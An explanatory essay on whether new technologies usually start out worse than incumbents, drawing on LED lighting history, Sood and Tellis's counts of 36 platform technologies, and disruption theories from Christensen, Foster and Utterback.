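# Whether new technologies usually enter below incumbent performance

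## What does it mean for a new technology to enter below the incumbent?

A common view in research on innovation is that a new technology starts out worse than the existing one, improves faster, and overtakes it once. One of the best examples is the light-emitting diode (LED), a semiconductor chip that glows when current passes through it. Monsanto and Hewlett-Packard launched the first LED products in 1968, according to *The Case for a National Research Program on Semiconductor Lighting* (Haitz, Kish and colleagues, 2000). Each lamp gave off about a thousandth of a lumen (the unit for visible light), and only in deep red. A 60-watt incandescent bulb, which makes light by heating a thin wire, gave about 900 lumens. LEDs have since overtaken incandescent bulbs. According to the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, the average LED now on sale gives close to 100 lumens per watt of electricity,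 while a typical halogen lamp, which is a refined incandescent bulb, gives about 20.

Researchers can count cases to find out whether most new technologies begin worse than the old ones, as the LED did, but the count depends on how they define "technology", "worse" and "begin".

The answer also matters for the forecast that cheap narrow AI services will start out worse than general agents, because that forecast may rely on the pattern that LEDs followed. A narrow AI service is a system that a company builds and sells for one bounded kind of task, such as transcribing medical dictation. A general agent is a single system that plans and acts across many kinds of task, from booking a trip to writing software.

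### Technologies and firms

Much of the vocabulary for these counts comes from two marketing researchers, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, who traced 36 technologies across seven markets. In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2010) object that earlier writers used "disruptive" both for a kind of technology and for the damage it did, which makes the claim that disruptive technologies disrupt hard to disprove. They define how a technology enters by what an observer can record on the day a product goes on sale.

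The incumbent technology, also called the dominant technology, is the one with the best performance in a market when a new one arrives. A market here means a group of customers with similar needs, such as people who want to light a room. The new technology is the one that arrives, whoever sells it. Established firms often sell new technologies. Philips, for example, already made incandescent bulbs when it brought out a lamp that excites a gas with microwaves. A newcomer firm is one that did not compete in the market before, such as RCA, which was not in the lighting market before it sold LEDs.

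By this definition, the incumbent when LEDs arrived was the discharge lamp, not the household incandescent bulb. Discharge lamps, such as fluorescent tubes, pass a current through a gas. They already gave more light per watt than incandescent bulbs, although incandescent bulbs sold best. Early LEDs were worse than both, so the choice of incumbent mattered only later. Around 2001, white LEDs gave about 20 lumens per watt, according to a speaker in the National Research Council's *Partnership for Solid-State Lighting* (2002). That was slightly better than an ordinary bulb, at 15, but far below the 60 to 100 that *The Promise and Challenge of Solid-State Lighting* (Bergh, Craford and colleagues, 2001) gives for fluorescent lamps.

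A technology enters from below if, when first sold, it performs worse than the incumbent technology on the measure that most buyers care about, and from above if it performs better. Sood and Tellis call these a "lower attack" and an "upper attack".

### Four choices behind any answer

Sood and Tellis treat technologies as separate only if they meet a need using different scientific principles, and call these platform technologies. Incandescence, fluorescence and light-emitting diodes are three examples. Under this rule, a compact fluorescent bulb is not a new technology because it only rearranges the fluorescent tube, nor is a tungsten filament, which is only a better part for an incandescent bulb. Floppy disks and hard disks count as one technology because both store data magnetically. A finer rule would count hundreds of improvements as new technologies, and where to draw the line is disputed.

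Calling a technology "worse" also requires a measure of performance. The primary dimension is the measure that most buyers in a market care about. Sood and Tellis use lumens per watt for lighting, megabytes per square inch for computer memory and dots per square inch for printers. For painkillers, they use the number of patients a doctor must treat for one to benefit. Secondary dimensions are the other attributes on which technologies compete, such as a lamp's size, working life, safety and brightness.

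How far a new technology starts below the incumbent depends on the measure, even in a case as clear as the LED. A household bulb gave nearly a million times as much light as the 1968 LED lamp. But the LED drew only 20 milliamps at a little under two volts, so it produced roughly 0.03 lumens per watt, about 500 times less than the bulb. The industry's preferred measure has also changed. Weinold argues in *The flaws in Haitz's law* that low brightness held LEDs back until about 2010, and that lumens per watt has mattered more since. Improving one can worsen the other, because a diode running on a higher current shines more brightly but wastes more of its power.

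A new technology can perform worse than the incumbent and also cost more. The first LEDs were worse than a light bulb and far more expensive. General Electric sold them for several hundred dollars each, as George Craford of the manufacturer LumiLeds recounts in the National Research Council volume.

Any technology comes in many products of uneven quality, so one has to be chosen to represent it. Sood and Tellis use the best product on sale at the time. That product can perform far better than the average one. LEDs average about 100 lumens per watt, while the best non-directional lamps on the market reach 210, according to the IEA's *Targeting 100% LED lighting sales by 2025*. Using the best product measures how far engineers have developed the technology's underlying principle, but it can mislead about what a typical buyer gets.

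The last choice is how to date a technology's entry. Sood and Tellis use the first commercial sale, because a principle may sit in laboratories for decades before anyone sells a product based on it. This choice affects the results because laboratory devices are usually crude, so dating entry from the invention would almost guarantee that a technology enters below the incumbent. When entry is dated from the first sale, a technology can enter above the incumbent if a firm holds it back until it outperforms everything on the market.

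The date of a technology's first sale can be hard to establish. Craford puts the first LED sale in 1962, the year General Electric demonstrated the device. Haitz and colleagues put the first products in 1968, but Allen (2003), who helped develop one of the early types, objects in *More on Early LEDs* that several manufacturers were already selling that type by then. Sood and Tellis choose 1971, with RCA. For white room lighting, the relevant date might be 1996, when white LEDs first became available according to Electronics For You's *How White LEDs Improved and Changed*. The LED entered below the incumbent on all of these dates, since Haitz and colleagues expected white LEDs to pass ordinary bulbs only in 2000. A technology that started closer to the incumbent's performance could count as entering above or below it, depending on the year chosen.

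### The picture of two S-curves

The textbook version of the common view is a graph of performance against time. Each technology has a trajectory, the path of its best available performance over time, and each trajectory is an S-curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off for good. The new technology's curve begins below the incumbent's, which is already high and flattening. The new curve then steepens, passes the old one, and levels off at a higher performance. The graph has exactly one crossing, a point in time at which one trajectory passes another.

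The graph packs together three claims, which different writers have defended for different reasons:

- The new technology starts below the incumbent.
- The trajectories cross once.
- The new technology finishes above.

A low start, a higher finish and a single crossing need not occur together. Plenty of technologies could start low and stay there, serving a few customers with unusual needs. Another could start above the incumbent and remain above, finishing higher without ever crossing. Or a technology could start low, take the lead, lose it when engineers improve the old technology, and win it back. It would then have started low and finished higher, but crossed three times. In general, a technology that starts and finishes above must have crossed an even number of times, possibly zero. One that starts below and finishes above must have crossed an odd number of times, but its start and finish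 alone don't show whether it crossed once or three times.

Unless, that is, the curves really are S-shaped. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here P is performance at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets how steep the climb is, and m is the time when the curve is halfway up. Two different curves of this form can meet at most twice, so if the new one starts below the old one and ends above it, they must cross exactly once. The claim of a single crossing therefore follows from the other two claims. But this depends on the definition's requirement that a trajectory flatten "for good". If a trajectory can stay flat for twenty years and then climb again, the curves can cross any number of times.

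### A worked example

Suppose households clean their drinking water with ceramic filters, which trap germs in fine pores. A firm then starts selling a purifier that kills germs with ultraviolet light. Most buyers care about how many litres a device cleans per hour, so that is the primary dimension. Weight is a secondary dimension, but hikers care about it a great deal. The ceramic filter weighs 4 kilograms and the ultraviolet purifier weighs half a kilogram, and neither weight changes over time.

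| Years since the first ultraviolet purifier went on sale | Ceramic filter, litres per hour | Ultraviolet purifier, litres per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 13 | 9 |
| 10 | 14 | 16 |

The ultraviolet purifier enters from below, at 3 litres against the incumbent's 10. If both technologies improve steadily between the fifth and tenth years, the purifier overtakes the incumbent a little after year eight. If weight had been the primary dimension, the same purifier would have entered from above, and there would have been no crossing.

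Now suppose a household needs only 8 litres per hour. By year five both products are good enough, and the lighter one may start to win ordinary customers even though it is still slower. Sood and Tellis draw a similar diagram to explain the theory of Clayton Christensen, the business scholar most closely associated with the idea of a low start. In their version, hikers and other niche buyers keep the new technology on the market until it is good enough for everybody else. This matters for the definitions because the purifier could take over the market in year six but not lead in performance until year nine.

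### Performance, sales and the fate of firms

A new technology overtakes an old one in performance when it surpasses it on the primary dimension, and in sales when products based on it outsell those based on the old one. Lighting has examples of each coming first. Bergh and colleagues recount that by the end of the 1970s LEDs had replaced incandescent bulbs as indicator lamps, the small lights on instrument panels. This was years before LEDs matched bulbs on efficiency, but indicator lamps don't need to light a room.

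In household lighting, LEDs became more efficient than ordinary bulbs long before they sold widely. Around 2001, by Craford's figures, a dollar bought one or two lumens of white LED light, or four 100-watt bulbs giving 6,000 lumens in total. Slightly better efficiency could not make up for that difference. According to Gerke, in *LED Lighting Products*, US sales of standard household LED bulbs took off only in the early to mid 2010s, when they grew more than a hundredfold as prices fell nearly tenfold. Even in 2015, only 4% of American households used mostly LEDs, according to survey figures in CleanTechnica's *More U.S. Homes Used LEDs Over Other Bulb Types For Indoor Lighting* (2026). By 2024, 90% used at least some, though that is a looser test than using mostly LEDs. The LED's victory therefore comes more than a decade later if it is dated by sales rather than by lumens per watt against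 the ordinary bulb.

Firm disruption occurs when a firm selling the new technology overtakes the market share of the largest firm selling the best-selling old technology. A new technology can overtake the old one in both performance and sales without causing firm disruption. Suppose ultraviolet purifiers outperform ceramic ones and win 60% of the water purifier market, but four new firms split that evenly, at 15% each. If the biggest ceramic company still holds 30%, it remains the largest firm in the business. It could also protect itself by selling ultraviolet purifiers, because Sood and Tellis record no firm disruption when the leading firm also builds the largest share in the new technology.

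The firm that overtakes the incumbent need not be a newcomer or the firm that launched the technology. Optel introduced liquid-crystal displays, but Samsung overtook the established monitor makers. Sood and Tellis (2014), in a later article on the same seven markets, say that in many cases the pioneer was not the firm that eventually succeeded. A market leader can also lose its place for reasons unrelated to a new technology, such as a rival making the same kind of product better or selling it for less. Sood and Tellis leave those cases out of their count of firm disruptions.

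## Why have so many writers expected new technologies to start out worse?

The idea that new technologies start out worse was common in management research well before "disruption" became a business word. In 1976, Arnold Cooper and Dan Schendel studied seven cases in which a new technology threatened an established industry, including diesel locomotives, ballpoint pens, transistors and jet engines. Utterback (1993), in *Radical Innovation*, quotes their summary of the usual sequence. The new technology is "initially crude and expensive", spreads from one small market to the next, and passes the old one in sales five to fourteen years after its introduction.

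Cooper and Schendel's questions inspired two more general theories. Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, published *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* in 1986, and James Utterback, an MIT professor, published *Mastering the Dynamics of Innovation* in 1994. Utterback states the claim most plainly, writing that when a challenger first appears, the established technology generally performs better or costs less, because nobody has perfected the challenger yet.

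The "or" makes Utterback's description loose, since it would still fit a technology that outperformed the incumbent from the first day but cost more. "Crude" is just as loose. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952 and flew much faster than propeller airliners but burned far more fuel. Whether it started out better or worse than they were depends on whether speed or fuel use mattered more to airlines.

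Utterback's paper pools 46 radical innovations from earlier studies and records who introduced each one. Firms entering the industry introduced 27, established firms introduced 12, and the other 7 were unclear. The paper doesn't count how many performed worse than existing products when they first went on sale, so the claim that new technologies start out worse rests on the case histories. Researchers often chose those cases because established firms had failed in them, and firms find it easier to dismiss a rival that looks poor at first, so the sample probably contains too many technologies that started out worse.

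### The handicaps of a young technology

The reasons for expecting new technologies to start out worse are more persuasive than the early evidence for it. A device works only as well as its weakest part, and a new device often has a part that nobody yet knows how to make. White LEDs needed a bright blue diode, which engineers didn't have until the early 1990s, about thirty years after General Electric demonstrated a red one.

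Foster's S-curve plots a technology's performance against the effort researchers have put into it, rather than against time. At the bottom of the curve, most experiments fail and a year of work yields little. Once researchers have solved the main problems, the same effort brings large gains, until the technology nears a physical limit.

A new technology also has few people working on it, and they often disagree about what to build. In 1970 several technologies were competing to replace magnetic core memory, which stored a computer's data on tiny magnetic rings. *The Dynamics of Competition and of the Diffusion of Innovations* (Utterback, Pistorius and Yilmaz, 2018) lists 26 firms in core memory. Among the challengers, 8 firms worked on plated wire, 6 on thin magnetic film and 13 on semiconductor chips, with some firms working on more than one. Because chips won, much of the work on the other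 two was wasted.

*Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* describes this early period as a "fluid" phase, in which firms change their products rapidly. Until customers settle on a standard design, buying specialised machinery or training workers for one version is risky. Early products therefore tend to be expensive and uneven in quality.

By the time a new technology appears, the old one has had decades of small improvements. Utterback cites two research managers, Ralph Gomory and Roland Schmitt, who said incandescent bulbs had become fifteen times as efficient as Edison's. A new lamp only as efficient as Edison's would have been far behind the bulbs in the shops. The old technology may also improve further once a rival appears. Utterback argues that it reaches its peak only after the new one seriously threatens to replace it, because established firms keep making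 their heaviest investments in the old one.

These handicaps make a low start likely, but they don't guarantee one, because a new scientific principle may have a much higher ceiling. Let L be a technology's ceiling, as in the logistic formula, and f the fraction of that ceiling that engineers have reached so far. A new technology enters from below if:

f(new) × L(new) < f(old) × L(old)

If the incumbent has reached 80% of its ceiling and the new technology's ceiling is ten times as high, the new technology matches the incumbent at only 8% of its own ceiling. The handicaps explain why a new technology starts at a small fraction of its ceiling, but not whether that fraction is small enough to put it below the incumbent. The first electric telegraphs were crude by later standards, yet they sent a message between cities in minutes when a rider needed hours.

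Firms can also hold a technology back until they have solved its worst problems. *Disruptive Timing* presents a formal model of disruption in which firms choose when to enter. Foster's S-curve therefore predicts low performance at first sale only if firms have a reason to sell early.

### Why anyone buys the worse product

One reason writers have expected new technologies to start out worse is that some customers will buy the crude version. Economic historians have described many technologies that survived this way. In a 1972 essay on how technologies spread, Nathan Rosenberg argued that most inventions are crude and inefficient when people first recognise them as inventions, and may have little or no advantage over existing methods. Joel Mokyr, in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), distinguishes "macroinventions", radical ideas without a clear precedent, from "microinventions", the small steps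 that make those ideas work well and become profitable.

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 is an example of a crude technology that found a niche. It wasted roughly 99% of the energy in its coal, but coal mines could use it to pump out water because the coal it burned cost them almost nothing. Later engineers, including James Watt, made the engine efficient enough to be useful elsewhere.

In *The Emergence of Emerging Technologies* (2002), Adner and Levinthal make niches part of a general theory. They argue that radical change typically comes from "a shift of an existing technical lineage to a new domain of application", rather than from a leap in the technology itself. One of their examples is wireless communication, which began in physics laboratories, then moved to ships, and only later to broadcasting. Telegraph cables could not reach ships, which had no better way to send messages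 over the horizon, so even poor radio equipment could sell.

On this theory, a technology may start out worse than the incumbent in its first, niche market, improve there for years, and then enter a larger market already better than the incumbent. LEDs were still worse than the incumbent when they entered room lighting, but the gap was much smaller than it had been in 1968. Researchers will therefore find more technologies that started out worse if they date entry from the first sale anywhere rather than from the first sale in the main market.

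A crude technology can grow without taking customers from the old one. When steam-powered machines began to make ice, Americans were already cutting it from frozen ponds and storing it for the summer. Utterback and colleagues report that demand for pond ice then tripled, because a year-round supply led people to use much more ice. They argue that old and new technologies often help each other grow at first and compete directly only later.

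### Christensen's narrower claim

Christensen's theory is the best-known account of why new technologies start out worse, but it covers fewer cases than Foster's or Utterback's. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Disruptive Innovation* (2018) that most innovations are "sustaining", meaning they improve a product in ways that mainstream customers already value. The rarer "disruptive" innovations start out worse on those measures but appeal to customers at the edge of the market because they are smaller, cheaper or more convenient.

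The theory begins with established firms improving their products faster than their customers' needs grow. That leaves room for a product that is worse but good enough, like the ultraviolet purifier in year five. (The usual diagram of the theory draws customers' needs as a single line, although, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* notes, needs vary from one customer to the next.)

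Established firms could sell the worse product themselves, but their managers see low margins, a small market and a product that their best customers can't use. They invest elsewhere, and a newcomer takes the business. As the newcomer's product improves, it suits more buyers. Drawing on mathematical models by Ron Adner and Peter Zemsky, Christensen and colleagues explain that the newcomer then moves into the more profitable part of the market, and the established firm, also looking for profit, retreats to even more demanding customers. Their examples include discount stores and steel minimills, which are small plants that melt scrap.

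Foster and Utterback both claim that new technologies generally perform worse than incumbents when they enter their markets. Counting how many do tests this directly. If most did not, the claim about performance would be wrong, though Utterback could still appeal to cost.

The same count tests Christensen only in part. His statement that most innovations are sustaining covers every better filament and faster chip, as well as new platform technologies. Suppose a market has 100 innovations, of which 90 refine existing products and ten are new platform technologies. If eight of those ten enter from below, Utterback is right about new technologies, and if only two do, he is wrong. Christensen is right in both cases, because at most eight of the 100 innovations are disruptive.

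Christensen's theory predicts that newcomer firms will win more often with disruptive innovations than with sustaining ones. He first saw this pattern in disk drives. Established firms tended to lead when an innovation improved capacity or recording density, while newcomer firms led when it made drives smaller, lighter or more rugged. To test the prediction, a researcher has to record which firms won as well as how each technology started.

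No count could show that disruptive technologies usually start out better on the traditional criteria, because the definition excludes any that do. Utterback and Acee (2002), in *Nano-technology*, summarise Christensen's term as a technology with lower cost and lower performance by traditional criteria, but higher performance on something ancillary. They call this conception useful but limiting. In a version published in 2005, they object that it emphasises only attack from below and ignores other patterns that may matter as much. Utterback is one of the main sources of the common view, but he didn't think every important technology followed it.

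### Disruptive to whom?

In reply to critics, Christensen and colleagues write that "no innovation is inherently disruptive". Whether an innovation is disruptive depends on how a particular firm makes its money. The internet, for example, disrupted retailers whose costs and routines depended on physical shops, but it was a sustaining innovation for mail-order retailers, who could use it to do more of what they already did.

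Whether a technology is disruptive also depends on what a firm does with it. In the 1950s the electronics company RCA tried to use transistors in products that already ran on vacuum tubes. Sony put them in pocket radios and sold those to teenagers who would otherwise have had no radio of their own. Sony later used improved transistors in televisions and eventually disrupted RCA. The paper argues that established firms often "cram" a potentially disruptive innovation into their existing market like this, which turns it into a sustaining one.

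This is a good reply to anyone who labels whole technologies as disruptive and then counts the established firms they ruined. It is weaker against a count based on starting performance, because an LED gives the same number of lumens per watt whether Philips or a newcomer sells it. The Sony case does show, though, that firms choose which market a technology enters first, and so which incumbent it has to match.

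The reply also makes the theory harder to refute, because the same innovation can be disruptive for one firm and sustaining for another. If a predicted failure doesn't happen, a defender can say that the innovation suited that firm's business model after all. The best answer is to make predictions in advance, and Christensen and colleagues describe several attempts:

- A 2004 book by Christensen and two co-authors made forecasts for six industries. Later events matched the forecasts in four of them.
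- Michael Raynor, a consultant who had written with Christensen, studied 48 new ventures at the chipmaker Intel. Researchers who didn't know the outcomes used the theory to predict from the business plans which ventures would survive, and it helped to a statistically significant degree.
- Raynor also gave some of these plans to business students at three universities. They predicted survival better after a basic lesson in the theory.

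These results are encouraging but weak. Only about 10% of the Intel ventures survived, so the studies depend on roughly five successes. Surviving is also much easier than overtaking a market leader. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the coarse measure. None of the three studies tests how often new technologies start out worse.

### The opposite expectation

Some writers expect the opposite, a new technology so good that the old one can't compete. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson took this view in 1986, the same year as Foster's book. They defined a technological discontinuity as an advance so significant that "no increase in scale, efficiency, or design can make older technologies competitive" (quoted in Rothaermel and Hill, 2005, *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*).

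This definition also determines the answer in advance, but in the opposite direction. A technology that performs worse than the incumbent and can't yet replace it doesn't count as a discontinuity. LEDs became a discontinuity in room lighting only once they performed much better than older lamps, so the decades when they performed worse aren't counted. Two researchers could each apply their own definition correctly and still classify the LED differently, one as a disruptive technology that started out worse and the other as a discontinuity that made older lamps uncompetitive.

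Tushman and Anderson also explain how a new technology can ruin established firms without starting out worse than the old one. They call a discontinuity "competence-destroying" if it requires skills that those firms don't have. Rothaermel and Hill give the example of electronic calculators, which replaced electromechanical ones. The new machines were more reliable and didn't need servicing, so general office equipment shops could sell them. The established manufacturers' engineering skills and their sales and service operations lost their value. The failure of established firms is therefore poor evidence that the new technology started out worse.

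Larry Downes and Paul Nunes go further in "Big-Bang Disruption", a 2013 article in *Harvard Business Review*. They describe products that are both better and cheaper than the incumbent's almost from launch, and that attract all kinds of customers at once instead of starting at the bottom of the market. One of their main examples is the free navigation app, which took customers from sellers of dedicated satellite navigation devices. Developers can make such products quickly by combining existing parts. Smartphones already had a screen, a processor and a satellite receiver, and customers had bought them for other reasons. This is close to Adner and Levinthal's idea of a technology that matures in one use before it moves to another.

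However, Sood and Tellis wouldn't count navigation apps as a new platform technology, because phones and dashboard devices both find their position from satellite signals. Downes and Nunes also chose striking successes, so it's impossible to tell from their examples how often new technologies start out better.

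## How many new technologies actually started out worse?

Roughly half of new technologies started out worse than the old ones, according to two counts by Sood and Tellis. In the first, from 2005, a majority of new technologies performed better than the old ones from the day they went on sale. In the second, which covers more markets, 47% started out worse. Neither count fits Foster and Utterback's expectation that new technologies generally start out worse. But both samples are small, and an oddity in the larger one could lower the share that started out worse from about a half to about a third.

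### Ten comparisons in four markets

In a 2005 *Journal of Marketing* article, Sood and Tellis traced 14 technologies for computer memory, printing, monitors and data transfer. The first technology in each of these four markets had no predecessor, which left ten to compare with the technology before them. Most of those ten performed better than their predecessors from introduction.

A majority of ten means at least six. If new technologies were equally likely to start out better or worse, six or more in a sample of ten would start out better about 38% of the time, so the result is quite compatible with even odds. It is much harder to reconcile with the view that new technologies nearly always start out worse. If 80% of them did, six or more in a sample of ten would start out better less than 1% of the time.

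In the same article, Sood and Tellis also write that each later monitor technology had inferior resolution when it came out, which seems to conflict with the statement that most new technologies started out better. Liquid-crystal, plasma and organic LED screens all followed the cathode-ray tube, the bulky glass tube of older televisions, and they make up three of the ten pairs. If all three started out worse, at least six of the other seven must have started out better to make a majority. So both statements can be true, but only if six or seven of the ten new technologies started out better and monitors were very unlike the other markets.

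The two statements could also be compatible because "inferior" may mean inferior to the cathode-ray tube, while the pairs compare each technology with the one just before it. For example, an old technology might score 10, a second might enter at 4 and improve to 5, and a third might then enter at 6. The third is better than its immediate predecessor but still well below the best product on sale. Beating the predecessor can never be harder than beating the best product on sale, so comparing successive pairs makes entry from above look at least as common as it would under the stricter definition in their later study.

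The result also depends on which markets are included. An earlier version, *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (Sood and Tellis, 2004), examined 23 technologies. The published version left out lighting and painkillers. By the later study's coding, two of the four lamps that followed the incandescent bulb entered below incumbent performance and two entered above it. Adding them would change a result of six out of ten to eight out of 14, a smaller majority.

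### Every technology in seven markets

For the larger study, Sood and Tellis chose seven markets by three criteria. Each market needed at least two technologies, so that one could overtake another. The set had to include both young and old markets, and it had to overlap with earlier research so that they could compare results. Within each market, they studied every platform technology ever sold, including those that never got beyond a niche.

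| Market | Platform technologies | Primary dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Computer memory (9) | Punched cards, magnetic, vacuum tubes, electrostatic tubes, acoustic delay lines, semiconductor, optical, magneto-optical, holographic | Megabytes per square inch |
| Monitors (6) | Scanning disk, cathode-ray tube, liquid crystal, plasma, organic LED, electroluminescent | Pixels per square inch |
| Printers (5) | Impact, pen plotter, inkjet, laser, thermal | Dots per square inch |
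| Lighting (5) | Incandescent, arc discharge, gas discharge, LED, microwave | Lumens per watt |
| Music recording (5) | Mechanical, electrical, magnetic, optical, semiconductor | Megabytes per square inch |
| Painkillers (3) | Opioids, anti-inflammatories, acetaminophen (paracetamol) | Patients treated for one to benefit |
| Data transfer (3) | Copper or aluminium wire, fibre optics, wireless | Bits per second |

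The great advantage of this study over the case histories that Foster and Utterback used is that it includes every technology, whether or not it destroyed a well-known company. Holographic storage, which few people have ever used, counts as much as the magnetic disk.

Sood and Tellis didn't choose their seven markets at random, and they describe four of them as consumer electronics. None of the seven is comparable to the locomotives and jet engines in the older case histories. Applying the result to transport or heavy industry therefore requires assuming that new technologies start out there much as they do in printers and memory.

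To code each entry, Sood and Tellis searched for records of how the new technology and its rivals performed when it first went on sale. They used technical journals, press releases, company timelines, industry association reports and museum records. Half of the 36 technologies entered before 1960, so many of these figures are old.

When a source gave only the total improvement over a period of years, Sood and Tellis assumed that the technology had improved at a uniform rate. Suppose an incumbent scored 10 in 1950 and 20 in 1960, and a new technology entered at 13 in 1955. A uniform rate puts the incumbent at 14 or 15 in 1955, depending on whether it gained a fixed percentage or a fixed amount each year, so the new technology would count as entering from below. But if the incumbent stayed at 10 until 1958 and then jumped, the new technology entered from above. Sood and Tellis find that most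 technologies improve in jumps, so the assumption is a poor guide to performance in any single year. The assumption should only matter where the two technologies were close in performance.

The coding also has no category for a tie and doesn't record the size of the gap. A technology that starts 2% behind the incumbent counts the same as the LED, which began at about a five-hundredth of a light bulb's efficiency. A forecaster therefore can't use the number of technologies that started out worse to estimate how far behind a new one is likely to be.

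Sood and Tellis followed 36 technologies for a total of 1,942 technology-years, an average of 54 years each. This is a lot of data on how performance changes, but it includes only 36 observations of where technologies start, because each technology enters its market only once.

### From percentages to counts

In a 2010 working paper, Sood and Tellis report that 47% of 36 technologies entered below incumbent performance. The count must be 17, since no other number out of 36 rounds to 47%, which leaves 19 that entered from above.

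The breakdown by type of firm and by price is a good check on the sizes of the two groups. Among entries from below, 47% came from newcomer firms and 12% were cheaper than the incumbent technology. Among entries from above, the figures were 58% and 11%. Because the counts must be whole numbers, only some group sizes can produce these percentages. The smallest group that fits 47% and 12% has 17 members (8 and 2 of them), and the smallest that fits 58% and 11% has 19 (11 and 2). These minimum sizes already add up to the full 36 technologies, so no other sizes are possible.

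| | Entered from below | Entered from above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold first by a newcomer firm | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Sold first by an established firm | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Total | 17 | 19 | 36 |

Other numbers in the working paper also fit this table. Sood and Tellis report a correlation of 0.1 between the type of firm and the type of entry, and the table gives 0.11. They also report that 29% of the technologies from established firms and 16% of those from newcomers later caused firm disruption, which matches 5 out of 17 and 3 out of 19.

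One number doesn't fit. Sood and Tellis test whether each split differs from 50–50 with a chi-squared statistic, which for two groups of sizes a and b is:

(a − b)² / (a + b)

For the 8 newcomers and 9 established firms that entered from below, this calculation gives 1/17, or 0.06, which rounds to the reported 0.1. For the 11 and 8 that entered from above, it gives 9/19, or 0.47, but the reported figure is 0.7. No split of 19 technologies gives 0.7, because the next most uneven split, 12 and 7, gives 1.3. The 0.7 is probably an arithmetic error, but it doesn't change the conclusion, since the statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

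Sood and Tellis also make a slip in their discussion, where they write that established firms introduced more technologies than newcomers. Their own percentages imply that established firms introduced 17 and newcomers 19.

Sood and Tellis published the final version in *Marketing Science* in 2011. In its abstract, they report the same 36 technologies and seven markets and again conclude that established firms introduced technologies from below as often as newcomers did, which is consistent with a split of 9 to 8. The abstract doesn't include an overall share for entry from below, so the 47% figure comes from the working paper.

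### The first technology in each market

If the counts add up to 36, they must include the first technology in each of the seven markets. That is strange, because the sample has no incumbent to compare those technologies with.

In lighting, Sood and Tellis code arc discharge and gas discharge as entering above the incumbent's performance, and the other three technologies, including incandescent light, as entering below it. But incandescent light, which they date to 1879, is the first lighting technology on their list, and the next dates from 1908. They don't name the incumbent that the first bulbs were worse than. They may have meant the carbon arc lamp, which was already lighting some streets in 1879, or they may have given first technologies a default code.

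The same puzzle arises with printers. In a separate check, Sood and Tellis describe all five printer technologies as more expensive at entry than the dominant one, although one of the five must have come first. For painkillers, they plot acupuncture alongside the drugs without counting it among the 36, which suggests that they sometimes looked outside the sample for a comparison. But they add that accurate records of acupuncture's effectiveness begin only in 1971, long after doctors started prescribing opioids.

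A first technology can in principle be compared with whatever people used before, since buyers in 1879 had other ways to light a street. But nobody can check how it was coded without a named rival and a figure for that rival's performance. In their analysis of overtaking, Sood and Tellis leave out the early years in which a market had only one technology. It is safest to do the same here and exclude the seven first technologies.

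That leaves 29 technologies. If x of the seven first ones entered from below, the share among the rest is:

(17 − x) / 29

Incandescent light is one of the seven, so x is at least 1. If Sood and Tellis coded only that one as entering from below, 16 of the remaining 29 technologies did so, or 55%. If they coded all seven that way, only 10 of the 29 did, or 34%. If they coded three or four that way, the share is 48% or 45%, almost the same as before the seven were removed.

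The oddity could raise the share of new technologies that started out worse to slightly over half at most, but it could lower the share by more, to a third. Even the higher figure doesn't support the claim that new technologies generally start out worse.

### What "usually" can mean with 36 technologies

Suppose for a moment that the 36 technologies are independent draws from a large population of platform technologies. The share in the sample, p, will differ from the true share by chance. A standard 95% interval for the true share, known as the Wilson interval, is:

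[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 17/36, n = 36 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 32% to 63%. We can also interpret the result by assuming a true share and calculating how often a sample of 36 would contain 17 or fewer technologies that entered below incumbent performance.

| True share entering from below | Chance of 17 or fewer in a sample of 36 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 43% |
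| 60% | 8% |
| 67% | 1% |
| 75% | 0.03% |

The data contradict the claim that new technologies usually start out worse if "usually" means three times out of four, but not if it means six times out of ten, since a result like this would then still turn up in about one sample in twelve. The data also don't rule out the opposite claim, that new technologies usually start out better, because a true share of 40% starting out worse is well inside the interval.

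The technologies aren't independent, though, which makes the real uncertainty larger. Every newcomer to a market faces the same measure of performance and often the same incumbent. If the incumbent happens to be unusually strong on that measure, one technology after another will enter below it. The 2005 article may contain an example. If all three later monitor technologies started out worse than their predecessors, then at most one of the other seven did. Were the worse starters scattered at random over the ten pairs, all three monitor pairs would be among them at most one time in 30. (This is less striking than it sounds, because any of the four markets could have been the odd one out.)

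Dependence can also work in the opposite direction, because a technology that enters from above becomes the new incumbent and raises the performance the next one has to beat. The seven markets are also not fully separate. Magnetic, optical and semiconductor storage appear in both computer memory and music recording, and both markets measure them in megabytes per square inch, so an improvement in magnetic recording could influence the coding in both.

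Statisticians often handle this kind of clustering by shrinking the sample to an effective size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the typical number of technologies in a market, about 5.8 with larger markets given more weight, and ρ measures how alike the technologies within a market are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than technologies from different markets, and 1 if all the technologies within each market enter the same way. The true value of ρ is unknown, but if it were 0.3, the 36 technologies would provide about as much information as 15 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 25% and 71%.

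Excluding the first technology in each market has a similar effect. Even before allowing for clustering, the interval is 20% to 53% if 10 of the remaining 29 technologies entered below incumbent performance, and 38% to 72% if 16 did.

These intervals account only for random sampling error, but Sood and Tellis did not choose their markets at random. A quarter of the technologies come from computer memory, so a different choice of markets could considerably change the share that started out worse.

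Despite this uncertainty, the data count against a strong rule that new technologies usually start out worse. Someone who had learned from the case histories to expect a low start nine times out of ten would have been wrong about half of these technologies. The data can't show whether the true share of technologies that start out worse is slightly above or below 50%. Even odds are a sensible starting point for a forecaster who knows only that a new platform technology is about to go on sale in a similar market.

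These odds apply only to platform technologies. Sood and Tellis left out new components and designs, such as Christensen's smaller disk drives, because there were too many to follow.

### Which firms sold them first

Sood and Tellis derive two hypotheses from Christensen's account of why established firms pass over worse products. The first is that newcomer firms are usually the first to sell technologies that enter below incumbent performance. The second is that established firms are usually the first to sell those that enter above it.

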